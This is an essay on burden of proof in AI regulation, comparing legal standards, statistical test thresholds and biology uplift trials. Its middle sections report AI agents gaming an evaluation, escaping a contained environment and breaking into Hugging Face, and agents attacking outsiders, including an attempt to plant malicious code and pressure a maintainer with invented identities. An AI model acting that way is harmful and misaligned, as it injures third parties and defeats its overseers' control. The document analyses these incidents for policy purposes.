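The Supreme Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), without a majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that the workplace-safety statute required OSHA to find that the existing limit left a significant risk, which the stricter limit could reduce. OSHA bore the burden of showing that such a risk was more likely than not. It had instead presumed that no level was safe, which in effect left employers to prove that some level was.

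Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not count as "significant." But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapors containing 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. He left the agency to judge the wide range of risks in between.

The water example gives only the odds of dying from a single drink, so the total risk depends on how many drinks people take. If each of the roughly 226 million people then in the United States took one such drink a day, one death per billion drinks would mean about 80 deaths a year. For software that answers enormous numbers of requests, a legislator would have to specify whether the risk is per request, per user or per year, because the same model could pass or fail depending on the unit.

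The plurality was more lenient about the quality of OSHA's evidence. The agency did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or come close to scientific certainty. If reputable scientific opinion supported it, the agency could use cautious assumptions about cancer and err on the side of overprotecting workers.

So the state had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but that risk could be as low as one in a thousand. Under the same standard, an AI regulator would have to persuade the decision-maker that the model probably created a significant chance of catastrophe, not that a catastrophe would probably happen. Critics sometimes treat these two claims as the same when they talk about speculation.

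The benzene case also shows how such a requirement can delay protection. OSHA prepared a quantitative assessment and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, seven years after the decision. The second rule had much better support than the first. Justice Thurgood Marshall had objected in dissent that the plurality was making workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline under a statute that let the Environmental Protection Agency act against emissions that "will endanger" public health. The judges held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can qualify. In a cost-benefit analysis, a restriction that costs *C* is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of a harm that would cost *H* by more than *C*/*H*. For a $1 billion delay and a $1 trillion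 epidemic, that threshold is 0.1 percentage points. An official who cannot tell a probability of one in a hundred from one in a hundred thousand cannot use this formula to decide.

Courts demand far stronger evidence when a law restricts speech because of its content. When California tried to ban the sale of violent video games to children, the Supreme Court said in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous studies could not save the law. Montana's Right to Compute Act applies much the same test to computing, so a regulator with evidence like OSHA's might well lose under it.

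None of these cases applies neatly to AI. Benzene had already killed people at high doses, and the open question was what happened at lower ones. Regulators have no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to extrapolate. Stevens was also interpreting one statute, so Congress could require a different finding from an AI regulator, or none, as it did when it made drug companies prove safety.

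### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or even harmful rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend which mistake governments should prefer. It does record that several companies voluntarily added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

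Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence is irreplaceable, but that demanding too much of it before regulating leads to systematic neglect of some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. They conclude that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, by actively helping people to identify, study and debate the risks. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help do this, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more to meet them.

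A critic can fairly reply that tobacco is a poor comparison. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking killed, and the industry was disputing a harm that had already happened on a vast scale. The tobacco case shows that companies will exploit a high standard of proof, which matters when they also hold the evidence, but it isn't evidence that a harm nobody has seen is real.

The proposal to produce evidence first survives this objection because it does not depend on any particular catastrophe being likely. A duty to test and report is much less burdensome than a ban, so a legislature can justify it with a weaker showing. That is roughly the reasoning behind the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Ball and others who oppose licensing accept some version of it. Casper and colleagues' principle does not settle how to treat a model that is ready for release while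 the evidence is still coming in. If a law requires evidence but sets no interim rule, the public bears the risk in the meantime.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have and in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents built on the models got around those controls, compromised parts of the company's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one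 another during the incident came from those 198.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It reports no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the intruders also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another, unnamed service.

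Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. It thought it might be a hosted model with its protections defeated or an open-weight model. An alert reached OpenAI's security staff on July 19, and they connected the two events the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier chances. A team at the company had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet in late May, and Axios reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

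The breach refutes the claim that the harm has never occurred if that harm is an AI system breaking into an outside company when no person told it to. A catastrophe as California's law defines one has still not happened, and critics can fairly say that the scenarios they called speculative were about such catastrophes.

The breach did more to weaken the claim that the causal path is unproved. In most stories about loss of control, a system first pursues its goal by means that nobody intended, then escapes its confinement, gains access to other computers and acts against outsiders before its owner notices. Skeptics could doubt each of these steps, but in July all of them occurred in sequence. The later steps, in which the system resists being shut down or uses its access to do lasting damage, did not occur. OpenAI stopped the runs and locked away the model's weights, but still called the episode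 a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

The breach shows very little about how likely such incidents are, because we would also need to know how many comparable tests ended without one. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This is the developer's own measurement. It means that a regulator who asks how likely a model is to break into other people's systems could get answers that differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on the setup.

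OpenAI's response also gives some support to Thierer's idea of learning by trial and error. The company paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models intended for release, required monitoring of the models' reasoning in more of its tests, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It concluded that its current monitors, had they been running, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But part of the harm fell on an outside company, and staff had seen warning signs for weeks without acting on them. A law that required actual harm could not have been applied until July, and for the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's, there would have been no known defendant.

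### The AI Security Institute's test

On July 25, four days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the breach, agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also began to attack outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

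AISI's security team discovered the activity on July 28, when its general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and shut down the runs within an hour. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself in real time.

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as is normal in such testing, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI says the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents that had everything they needed acted the same way.

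The attempts failed, so the incident is not evidence of harm in the strict sense that Thierer's later formula requires. It is still considerable evidence under a rule about danger, because AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and were stopped by people being alert rather than by any technical barrier.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study at AISI, tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked people because it believed they were fictional, as its description of them as "personas" belonging to the exercise suggested. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding facts which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, when asked directly,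 that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. After 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

An honest mistake therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they call their evidence for this indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They have fairly good evidence of which conditions lead to the behavior, but much weaker evidence of why. The epidemiologists who studied smoking were in a similar position, and governments eventually acted on their findings.

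### How often it happens

AISI said that it could not tell how likely such behavior was in other settings. Figures published since then show why. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21 percent) of the real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight recent models in 100 simulated hacking challenges where the model could attack an uninvolved party. Mythos 5 carried the attack through to its last stage in 60 percent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did.

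These percentages could be too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may not have believed its attacks were real. Newer models from Anthropic attacked much less but suspected far more often that they were being tested, and the researchers cannot say whether the models had improved or had recognized the test. When Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, which suggests that it might attack more often where attacking was easier. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat such misbehavior as important evidence even when the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, since some models also say this in ordinary use.

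Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. All four happened during exercises in which the models were told they were in a simulation, but an evaluation partner's faulty setup had connected them to the internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

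A claim that a harm has never occurred is only as reliable as the search for that harm. From January until July 30, when Anthropic publicly described the first three cases, anyone who said that no Claude model had ever broken into a stranger's system would have been wrong. The public had no way to check, because only Anthropic could search for such cases.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, compared with roughly one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI. Neither rate is the probability a regulator would need, because most of the 481 million transcripts offered little opportunity to attack anyone, while AISI's runs offered an unusually good one. To get a usable rate, a regulator would first have to decide what counts as an opportunity, and then find out how many opportunities arise in ordinary use.

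Under the benzene standard, a regulator could make a respectable case today that some frontier agents pose a significant risk to outsiders when they run without their usual safeguards and have a route to the internet. The regulator could cite real incidents, published experiments and reputable scientists. AISI's rate of one in five is also far above Stevens's one in a thousand, although AISI counted failed attempts and Stevens counted deaths. The case against the public versions of the same models would be much weaker, because their filters are on and nobody outside the companies has a comparable count.

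For biological weapons, the regulator would have no incident to use as evidence. Making such a weapon requires physical laboratory work, and researchers can test a model's effect on that work only through substitute experiments, such as comparing novices who have a model's help with novices who have only the internet.

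## Reading a test result that is too close to call

Experiments like these produce a score, such as the share of novices who finish a task or the share of tasks that a model completes. To apply a burden of proof, a regulator must know the score at which the law lets the state act. That score is rarely the same as the legal limit, because a test only samples a model's ability and chance affects every sample.

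### Turning the burden into a score

Suppose the law forbids the release of any model that can complete more than 50 percent of a defined class of dangerous tasks. Nobody can give the model every such task, so testers pick 100 at random and count the successes. The model's true rate is the share it would complete if it tried them all, and the score is an estimate of that rate. Suppose the law also allows a 5 percent chance of error. If a model's true rate is exactly 50 percent, the party with the burden of proof may then win by luck no more than 5 percent of the time. (The example ignores weak elicitation, which would make every score too low.)

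A model exactly at the limit succeeds as often as a fair coin lands heads. In 100 tosses, the coin averages 50 heads, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. It gives from 45 to 55 heads about 73 percent of the time.

To prove danger, the regulator needs a score that a model at the limit would rarely reach by luck. Such a model scores 58 or more about 6.7 percent of the time, which is too often, and 59 or more about 4.4 percent of the time. The regulator therefore needs at least 59 successes. Likewise, a model at the limit scores 41 or less about 4.4 percent of the time, so the developer needs a score of 41 or lower to prove safety.

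Scores from 42 to 58 prove neither that a model is over the limit of 50 nor that it is under it, so the burden of proof alone decides the outcome. A model that scores 55 is lawful if the regulator must prove danger and blocked if the developer must prove safety. The nine points between 50 and 59 are a guard band, a margin that determines which party bears the measurement uncertainty. A regulator-proves rule places the band above the limit, which protects the developer, while a developer-proves rule places it below the limit, which protects the public.

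The table shows how often each rule would release a model after a test of 100 tasks.

| Model's true success rate | Released if the regulator must prove danger | Released if the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | over 99% | 62% |
| 45% | over 99% | 24% |
| 50% | 96% | 4% |
| 55% | 76% | under 1% |
| 60% | 38% | under 1% |

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect. A model with a true rate of 60 percent averages 60 successes, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so it reaches the 59 needed to prove danger only about 62 percent of the time. The regulator would miss the danger in the other 38 percent of tests, even though the model is well over the limit. A developer who must prove safety would likewise fail in about 38 percent of tests of a model whose true rate is 40 percent.

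More tasks reduce both kinds of mistake. With 400 tasks, the standard deviation for a model at the limit is 10 successes, or 2.5 percentage points instead of 5. The regulator now needs 217 successes, or about 54 percent, and a model with a true rate of 60 percent reaches that about 99 percent of the time. But halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks, and any test can still miss a model that is close enough to the limit. The 400-task test would catch a model with a true rate of 52 percent only about 20 percent of the time.

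These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but real test batteries often contain overlapping tasks. If the 100 tasks were really 20 groups of five that a model always passed or failed together, the test would yield only 20 independent results. The regulator would then need 15 of the 20 groups, or 75 percent, to prove that the model was over a 50 percent limit.

### What the 5 percent does

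The 5 percent error rate is a scientific convention, and it is much stricter than the usual civil standard, which is whether something is more likely than not. Someone who started with no view of a model's true rate and then saw it score 55 would put the chance that it was over the limit at about 84 percent. Under the civil standard, the regulator would win at 55, and even at 51. A critic who wanted regulators to meet the 5 percent convention would be asking for more than the plurality in the benzene case required of OSHA.

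Changing the legal limit can have the same effect as changing who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must prove safety and the limit is 67 percent, a score of 58 passes and a score of 59 fails. The result is the same if the regulator must prove danger and the limit is 50 percent. A legislature that puts the burden on the state can therefore offset the effect by setting a lower limit.

The burden of proof affects who will pay for a better test. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer whose model scores 55 out of 100 gains nothing by running 300 more tasks. If the developer must prove safety, the maker of a model with a true rate of 40 percent can raise its chance of approval from 62 to 99 percent by running 400 tasks instead of 100. Developers have the models and the computers, so they can usually reduce the doubt more cheaply than the state can. Critics of licensing can reply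 that a statute could require 400 tasks and leave the burden of proof on the regulator. That would work where the tests are automated and somebody can write enough good tasks.

A developer that has the burden of proof may also be tempted to keep testing until its model passes. A model at the limit passes a 100-task test about 4 percent of the time, but if its developer can run 20 fresh tests and submit the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 60 percent. The error rate is meaningful only if the developer has to report every test it ran.

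### Machine parts, athletes and food

The International Organization for Standardization's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) covers how to decide whether a machine part meets its specification. By default, measurement uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove something. Suppose a shaft must be between 10.00 and 10.10 millimeters wide, and the instrument may be off by 0.01. A supplier can prove that the shaft is good with a reading between 10.01 and 10.09, and a buyer can prove that it is bad with a reading below 9.99 or above 10.11. At 10.105, neither can prove anything. The 2013 edition included rules for such cases.

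The engineers' rule is neutral between buyers and sellers, so a legislature can't use it to decide whether developers should have to prove safety or regulators should have to prove danger. It only determines how much margin each party needs once that party has a claim to prove.

Anti-doping rules are less neutral, because they give athletes the benefit of the doubt for some drugs. Athletes may have a certain amount of these drugs in their bodies, called the threshold, and laboratories report a violation only above a higher figure, the decision limit. *Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances* (2012) discusses how the World Anti-Doping Agency uses measurement uncertainty to set decision limits. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per milliliter of urine and the decision limit is 1,200. The agency sizes the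 gap so that a laboratory can be about 95 percent confident that an athlete above the decision limit was over the threshold. Most banned substances have no threshold, and any confirmed amount counts as a violation.

European food law gives the seller a similar advantage. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 333/2007* (2007), which covers lead, cadmium and other contaminants, inspectors may reject a shipment only if the laboratory result exceeds the limit "beyond reasonable doubt." Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2782* (2023), on the poisons that molds produce, inspectors apply this standard by subtracting the measurement uncertainty from the result and rejecting the food only if the remainder is still over the limit. Laboratories calculate the uncertainty so that they can be about 95 percent confident that the true value lies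 within that margin of the result.

The margin can be large. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* (2026), which applies to pesticides from January 1, 2027, sets the uncertainty for nearly all of them at 50 percent of the measured value. If the limit is 1 milligram per kilogram, a shipment that measures 2.2 fails because subtracting the uncertainty leaves 1.1, but a shipment that measures 2.0, twice the limit, passes.

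The pesticide regulation makes an exception when the amount found could push a person's short-term intake above the dose considered safe. The authority may then use a smaller margin as a precaution, either by relying on the laboratory's own, lower estimate of its uncertainty or by accepting a lower level of confidence. The state still carries the burden of proof, but it needs less certainty when the danger is immediate. This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants regulators to have to prove that a model is dangerous but worries about catastrophes.

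### Why food inspectors can afford to lose close cases

A food inspector who lets a doubtful shipment through usually risks little. Many pesticide limits are set far below the dose expected to cause harm, so food that measures somewhat over the limit is unlikely to hurt people. A bad shipment reaches a limited number of customers, and officials can test the next one from the same seller. With thousands of shipments a year, a regulator can also accept a known chance of error on each one, because the total harm is predictable.

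Inspectors also control the evidence, because they take the samples themselves. They can set aside duplicates so that the seller can check the result or a reference laboratory can settle a dispute. Repeating a chemical test is cheap, and the pesticide regulation requires a second independent measurement before officials can find a violation. The laboratory measures the harmful substance itself, so there is no need to argue about whether a high lead reading means that the food contains lead.

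Automated AI tests meet the condition that tests be cheap to repeat, and may meet it better than chemistry tests do. A tester can run hundreds of tasks overnight, as long as experts have written enough tasks that differ enough to count separately. Trials with human participants are harder to repeat. One of the people who ran a large biology trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and that the main obstacle to running more of them is a lack of skilled people rather than a lack of money.

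The other conditions mostly fail for frontier models. A regulator can't obtain a model on its own before release, because the developer has the only copy. A score on substitute tasks is evidence of danger only if the substitutes are good. And legislatures have no long record of injuries from which to judge whether a limit of 50 percent leaves a wide margin of safety or none.

Whether the harm is bounded depends on its type and on how the developer releases the model. If a company offers a model only through its own service, a regulator who loses a close case can gather more evidence and try again, and a court can order the company to withdraw the model. The food rules would suit such a model reasonably well if the feared harm were a modest increase in fraud, but they would be a bad fit for a model with public weights if the feared harm were an epidemic. A regulator also can't rely on mistakes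 averaging out, as they do over thousands of shipments, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology comes from Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally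 block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse. But with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter of what they would be without it, or raising them to more than two and a half times that level.

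If a law forbade models that more than double a novice's chance of success, the regulator could not prove that these models do, because the interval extends far below 2. The models would therefore be lawful if the regulator had the burden of proof. The developer could not prove that they don't, because the interval also extends above 2, so they would be blocked if the developer had the burden, even though the AI group did worse. A 95 percent interval allows 2.5 percent error at each end, which is a little stricter than in the 100-task example, but allowing 5 percent would not change either result. If the law instead forbade tripling a novice's chance, the models would be lawful under both rules, because the interval's upper end, 2.62, is below 3.

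When a test this weak fails to find danger, the result is only weak evidence of safety. The trial was large for its field, but the researchers planned it assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. Given the 6.6 percent success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that success rate would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

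Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), and the group was further along at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5 percent chance that it helps at all. A regulator could win on that estimate if the law required showing only that the models probably help novices, but would lose if it required showing that they probably double a novice's chances, because the same range implies only about a one in eight chance of that.

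Critics of licensing can find some support in the trial. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, about five times the share that did. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the models often gave the AI group wrong DNA sequences. Even a much larger benefit from AI might not increase the danger proportionately. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

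But tests on a computer gave very different results. OpenAI's o3, which was among the models in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices digital biology tasks instead of laboratory work. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and better than experts on three of the four that had expert scores. If a statute left the choice of test open, each side could bring a study that favored it. The laboratory trial is closer to what a would-be attacker has to do, but it omitted obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

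The trial's results were published in February 2026, about six months after it ended. Two of the models that participants used, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had come out during the trial, and newer ones had followed by the time of publication. If a regulator had to wait for such a trial before acting, a model could be obsolete before the case against it was ready. Every model could be obsolete before it reached the market if developers had to wait for a trial before release.

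### Anthropic's decision to act without proof

One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. These protections included filters that block help with biological weapons as the model writes, and tighter security around the weights. The threshold in the company's policy, quoted in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." The company added the protections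 because it could not rule the danger out.

Anthropic's policy required it to strengthen its protections unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The company had imposed on itself a rule that put the burden of proof on the developer and included a guard band.

In the test most like Active Site's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to count the model as safe.

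The size of the groups justified that caution. Anthropic reported both averages with a margin of 13 points either way. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). A regulator trying to prove significant added risk would have to show a ratio of at least 5, and a developer trying to prove acceptable risk would have to show a ratio of at most 2.8. Neither could do so with this test, so a regulator with the burden of proof could not have used it to force Anthropic to add the protections.

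The simplest rule requiring developers to prove that a model is safe would have kept Opus 4 off the market. Instead, Anthropic released it with the protections and said it might remove them if further testing showed that they were unnecessary. If they were unnecessary, the harm was some extra computing and some legitimate questions blocked by mistake. The complaint that putting the burden of proof on developers amounts to a ban is much weaker when an unclear result leads only to safeguards that the developer can later remove. Anthropic kept the protections for later models that came close to the threshold. It reports that it now treats its newer model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones, and applies the same level of protection.

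Even a company that accepts the burden of proof has to decide what counts as unclear. For a set of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 percent as ruling out the dangerous ability, a score above 80 percent as evidence of it, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 55 and 63.5 percent, both in the middle range. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the stricter protections, relying on other evidence, including a ratio of 1.7 in the planning test and the opinion of Deloitte's biosecurity specialists. That may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic both chose the cutoffs and judged which of its models was too close to them.

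## Getting evidence when the developer controls the tests

Anthropic could choose its own cutoffs because nobody else had the models to test. Before releasing a model, a developer also decides which outsiders may test it, which version they see, what tools and how much time they get, how hard anyone tries to draw out its abilities, and which results are published. A regulator who has to prove that the model is dangerous starts with the evidence available after those decisions.

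### What the developer decides

A developer saves many versions of a model during training and may keep several afterwards, and the version that testers receive limits what they can prove. Testers need a version without refusals to prove the capability charge, and the public product with its filters on to prove that the safeguards are inadequate. For an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes testing a variant with reduced safety training on covert influence campaigns, and testing the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that protect the public product. Anthropic's tests are sensible ways to measure ability, but a regulator could not use either result to show that the public product's protections fail.

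The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, and its other work calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early". If a developer keeps training after it supplies a snapshot, the scores are for a model that no customer will use. The versions can differ without any intent to mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, or update a model halfway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results.

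Outside testers usually work quickly and remotely, sending requests to the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the caps on these requests as "crushingly low". METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 to judge how far it could automate AI research, whereas the novices' biology trial took eight weeks. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

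Elicitation also depends on the developer, because it knows best which instructions and tools suit its model. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the software in which GPT-5.6 Sol works as a coding agent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to draw out dangerous abilities by rewording instructions, training the model further and giving it tools. But the company would seek outside views on its test protocols only "as deemed appropriate". The assessment scores the company at 25 percent on that point and recommends that outsiders validate the protocols instead of just contributing information.

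Developers also influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Earlier in the year, METR studied the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI under terms that did not let the companies veto the final publication, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any of the four could have dropped out silently partway through. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

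METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside assessment so far. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. The published version may be enough for an investor or a journalist, but a regulator in a contested hearing needs evidence that the other side's lawyers can examine.

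Laws that require publication help less than they might. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that a company can comply with California's SB 53 while disclosing little. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework covers its risk practices only in cursory and general terms.

The developer largely chooses its testers as well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes safety policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it when it is "available and feasible". Researchers without an invitation can test the public product, but a company's terms of service may forbid the kind of probing that finds dangerous flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should run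 broad programs for reporting flaws, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, as software companies already do for people who find security holes.

Under the Illinois law, companies pay the auditors who check them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible, and thinks the state lacks the resources to prevent it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that secrecy leaves the checking of safety claims mostly to the companies and the evaluators they hire.

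### When a test draws out too little

Of all these decisions, the effort put into elicitation most affects whether a regulator can prove its case. In the earlier example, the legal limit is 50 percent, and the regulator needs 59 successes in 100 tasks to prove danger. If a model's true success rate is 65 percent, a fair test proves that it is dangerous about 91 percent of the time.

Suppose the testers draw out only three quarters of that ability, perhaps because they had too little time or could not give the model the right tools. The model then completes about 49 percent of the tasks, as a weaker model just under the limit would, and its chance of reaching 59 falls below 3 percent. If the regulator runs 400 tasks, it needs 217 successes, and the model gets that many less than 2 percent of the time. The longer test measures the 49 percent more precisely, but that figure still understates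 the model's ability. More testing reduces random error but not this bias, because every extra task has the same flaw.

The table shows results for the same model, whose true rate is 65 percent, on tests of different quality. The last column applies the opposite rule, under which the developer needs 41 successes or fewer to prove safety.

| Share of ability drawn out | Average score | Regulator proves danger (100 tasks) | Regulator proves danger (400 tasks) | Developer "proves" safety (100 tasks) |
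|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 91% | over 99% | under 1% |
| Nine tenths | 58.5% | 50% | 96% | under 1% |
| Three quarters | 49% | under 3% | under 2% | 7% |
| Half | 32.5% | under 1% | under 1% | 97% |

The last column is a problem for people who want developers to prove safety. A developer that draws out half of this model's ability would "prove" it safe 97 percent of the time, so reversing the burden of proof does not fix a bad test. It helps only if the developer must also show that it elicited the model's ability well, so that doubts about the test count against the developer.

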